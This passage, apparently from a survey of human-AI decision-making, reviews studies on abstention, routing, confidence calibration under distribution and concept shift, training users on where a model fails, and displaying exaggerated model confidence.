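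A model's declining to predict helps only if the person makes fewer errors on those cases than the model would have. In the earlier formula for team error, passing a type of case to the person changes the error rate for that type by h(r) − m(r), the person's error rate minus the model's.

Liu and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. The model was more accurate than people on the unfamiliar short biographies, so declining all of them would have added about 8 errors per 100. For the young defendants in the ICPSR data, declining would have prevented about one error per 100, but people would have had to do much more work.

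*Routing* compares how well a person and the AI are likely to make each decision, then assigns it to one of them. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) trains a second model to make these assignments to get the best total result, and extends the method to handle changes in the inputs. But this comparison requires evidence of how well people decide similar cases, and records from before a shift may contain few cases like the new ones.

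### Why confidence scores fail after a shift

Many systems use a model's confidence score to decide when to warn or abstain. The score comes from the same fitted model as the prediction, so it can be wrong for the same reasons.

A hypothetical credit model fitted to borrowers with debts of up to $50,000 gives a borrower with no debt a 5% chance of default and one with $50,000 of debt a 38% chance. If the model is a logistic regression, it extends the same trend to a borrower with $150,000 of debt and gives a 99% chance of default. This is the most confident of the three predictions, even though the model has no data on debts that large. More flexible models extrapolate less predictably, but they can also be very confident about inputs unlike any in training.

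*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark, compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data under progressively stronger shifts. Confidence became less reliable with every method as the shift grew stronger. Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not ensure good calibration after a shift. One standard remedy, rescaling a model's confidence to match its results on held-out data, worked well before a shift but much less well after it. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks stayed most reliable under shift.

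In a later example, the content moderation study by Lai and colleagues applied a model trained on Wikipedia comments to Reddit. Of the comments to which the model gave at least a 93% probability of being abusive, only 58% were abusive. A moderator could not have avoided these false alarms by acting only on the most confident predictions.

Newer methods keep correcting the uncertainty estimates during use. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies sets of possible answers that a person and a model build together. For example, a doctor might get a set of three possible diagnoses, with a target that 90% of such sets contain the right one. The share that do is called *coverage*. In simulations, either the person's way of deciding or the amount of noise changed partway through a stream of cases. With a fixed method, coverage drifted away from the target and did not recover.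 With a method that kept adjusting, coverage stayed close to the target and was higher than the person achieved alone, while the sets remained small.

This kind of correction depends on learning the right answers quickly. A lender, for example, would be correcting this year's estimates with the results of loans made under earlier conditions. Coverage is also an average, so a method can reach 90% overall by covering 95% of routine patients and 70% of atypical ones, if atypical patients make up a fifth of the total.

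### Changes that inputs cannot reveal

Better tests for unfamiliar inputs cannot solve the problem of concept shift. Any such test looks at a patient's inputs x and decides whether to raise a flag. Let D(x) be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The share of patients it flags is

Σ P(x) D(x)

and the outcome y appears nowhere in this sum. In pure concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so the test flags exactly the same share of patients before and after. Examining more patients does not help, and neither does a more sophisticated test, as long as it uses only inputs. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with certain laboratory results, those patients still look familiar to COMPOSER, and it will keep giving them the old risk.

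The two kinds of shift often occur together. A rise in interest rates, for example, changes both the risk for a given borrower and who applies for loans. A test on inputs may detect the change in applicants, but such a warning would be partly luck, and it would not show how much the risk for a given borrower had changed.

The people using a model may provide another sign, because they can know things that its inputs omit. Byun and Wilder tested whether rules for combining human and model forecasts still work on new subjects. They also tracked

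Cov(person's forecast, model's forecast) / Var(model's forecast)

which measures how much the person's forecasts tend to change when the model's do. Nobody needs to know the outcomes to calculate it. On a forecasting benchmark, large changes in this ratio sometimes coincided with changes in how well the combination worked, but Byun and Wilder conclude that the relationship between people and models can change in ways that are hard to anticipate.

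A hospital could monitor such a ratio at little cost. If doctors know about the new drug and the model does not include it, their forecasts should begin to diverge from the model's. The ratio might not change if the doctors' knowledge is also out of date, or if they have become used to copying the model. For the ratio to be useful, the hospital would have to calculate it from forecasts that doctors made before seeing the model's prediction.

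### Lessons on where a model works

Because no automatic warning catches every failure, some researchers have tried to teach people which cases a model tends to get wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the preparation of such lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

One method for training users first records how people answer alone and when they choose to use the model. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they changed whether they used the model. A language model describes each group in words, and the program improves the description by finding cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. The result is a rule such as "ignore the AI on highways at night".

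The lessons, which the researchers call *onboarding*, teach one rule at a time. A person answers an example with the model's help and learns whether they and the model were right. They then see the rule, more examples from the same group, and how well people and the model perform on that group. At the end, the person repeats the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with paid online participants. In one, people decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. Some participants saw the relevant rule as a recommendation beside each prediction, either in addition to the training or instead of it.

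| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| **Model alone** | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| **Person with model, no lessons** | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| **Person with model, after lessons** | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| **After lessons, with recommendations** | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| **Recommendations only** | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points, and people also answered faster. A simpler course, which gave examples and feedback but no rules, led to 80.4% accuracy. The 2.2-point difference between the two courses could easily be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much the rules contributed.

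The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Here the model was about 20 points more accurate than the people, so ignoring it would help in fewer cases, and its explanations could be convincing even when it was wrong. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by 5 points and added 6 seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), but there was no sign of a benefit.

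*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested a simpler approach with 225 people on three classification tasks. The researchers told participants that a model was 90% accurate. For a third of the cases, some participants also saw a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". These descriptions could improve participants' accuracy by helping them notice the model's failures and by making them rely on it more elsewhere.

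In both studies, the rules still applied when people used them. Mozannar and colleagues drew the lessons and the test from the same datasets, and in the other study the researchers made the model's errors fit the descriptions. After concept shift, such a rule could do harm, like the clinician's habit of accepting model B for routine patients in the earlier example.

### Rules written on the new data

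One way to avoid this is to let people study the model on the cases they will face. Lai and colleagues' participants did this when they wrote keyword rules for trusting the Wikipedia-trained model on Reddit, but their rules did no better than keyword filtering without a model.

Some participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. The list did no harm on Wikipedia comments, but on Reddit comments, people who saw it wrote less precise sets of rules than people who saw only the model's classifications or people who worked without the model. The list seems to have led them to a common swear word that usually signals an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appears in harmless Reddit comments.

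The list helped people write rules faster, but the rules were worse. The same could happen to a lender who gets a list of the factors that matter most to a credit model. The lender would look at those factors first, though they may have become less informative among the new borrowers.

### Practice at finding errors

Practice at finding a model's mistakes might help people judge its advice better. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants judged ten reviews alone and then with advice that was right 80% of the time. Most then did a debugging exercise on eight more reviews, in which they corrected the model's explanations and learned whether its advice had been right. Finally, participants judged another ten reviews with advice.

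Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% among participants who did the exercise. When they started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to its advice 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% after. They also became slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the model's advice was wrong. Like the instruction to be sceptical described earlier, the exercise seems to have made people more doubtful without making them better at finding errors.

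One explanation is that the model's advice was wrong for four of the eight practice reviews, but for only two of every ten in the main task. A participant who took the practice reviews as typical would conclude that the model was right half the time. People already underestimated the model, guessing that it had been right on about 6 of the first 10 reviews when it had been right on 8.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the debugging exercise helps, but weaker evidence that it caused the decline. A control group judged the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback, and the changes in accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly across the groups. Some of the decline may therefore have come from tiredness or from the second set of reviews.

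### Disclosing strengths and limits

A system can also display information about its limits while people are using it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above $80,000. The model was right in 80% of the study's cases. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would be wrong. The tree sorted the people whose incomes were being predicted into groups of similar people, and the screen showed the first model's accuracy for the relevant group.

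| Help on the screen | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| **None** | 78.0% |
| **Prediction only** | 79.0% |
| **Prediction and overall accuracy of 80%** | 79.6% |
| **Prediction and accuracy for similar people** | 81.5% |
| **Prediction and the model's confidence** | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. Both were also slightly more accurate than the model, which suggests that information about individual cases is more useful than one overall figure. Explaining the model's weaknesses by group had no clear advantage over showing its confidence.

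The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that four came with a low score and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw confidence or group accuracy followed the low-scoring errors less often and the high-scoring errors more often. People still did better overall with the scores because they were informative about most cases. After a concept shift, both kinds of score would still reflect the old data, and more errors would come with high scores.

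In their skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues tested the effect of giving users information about the model before they used it. Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth had both and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output. During the task, all participants saw a score for how closely each image resembled the training data.

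Disclosing the limits affected how people rated individual predictions, mainly compared with the introduction that had no examples. It did not affect overall trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as general willingness to trust. Whether the examples were of confident or unconfident predictions made no detectable difference. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 images, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right.

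Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of images accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, and the introduction for about another 3%. Part of this difference comes from how the match was measured. The model performed differently on each set, so the match would have varied between sets even if everyone had given every prediction a trust rating of 70%. The difference was much smaller in the ratings themselves, where the image set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for another 5.4%.

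### Overstated confidence

All these remedies try to give users a more accurate picture of the model, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that an inaccurate picture can lead to better decisions.

Participants answered a two-choice question, such as which city a photograph showed, by moving a slider to express their confidence. They then saw advice and could adjust their answer. The advice came from averaging other people's answers, but the researchers presented it as coming from an AI system. In the first data they collected, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used this data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers. They considered displays of the form

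displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

where A is the log-odds of the model's preferred answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The best display exaggerated confidence, apparently because people needed a strong signal before they would reconsider.

In experiments on four tasks, exaggerating the confidence shown with advice made participants' final answers more accurate on nearly all of them. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with showing unexaggerated confidence. The gains were larger where the advice was more accurate.

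Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that exaggerating the advice's confidence can mislead users, and say their method is not suitable for practical use. Apart from the ethical objection, exaggeration can lead to more errors if a shift makes the advice less accurate. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the advice 88%, and their errors are unrelated. Each time the display leads the person to switch to advice they disagreed with, the expected number of correct answers rises by about 0.52. If a shift lowers the advice's accuracy to 60%, each switch lowers the expected number by about 0.22, but the display still encourages people to switch. The participants also received no feedback. Doctors who learned outcomes could find that predictions labelled 96% were right 90% of the time, and might then discount honest warnings too.

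Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a different recommendation from experiments on fact-checking. They also found that people responded too little to confident predictions, but attributed this more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI. The best policy they identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, showing them its full prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the predictions.

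That policy does not require misleading anyone, but it depends even more on the AI's confidence being right. A person who sees an overconfident prediction can still reject it. When the AI decides its confident cases alone, nobody reviews the errors caused by a concept shift unless the organisation also sends a random sample of those cases to people and later checks both answers against the outcomes.
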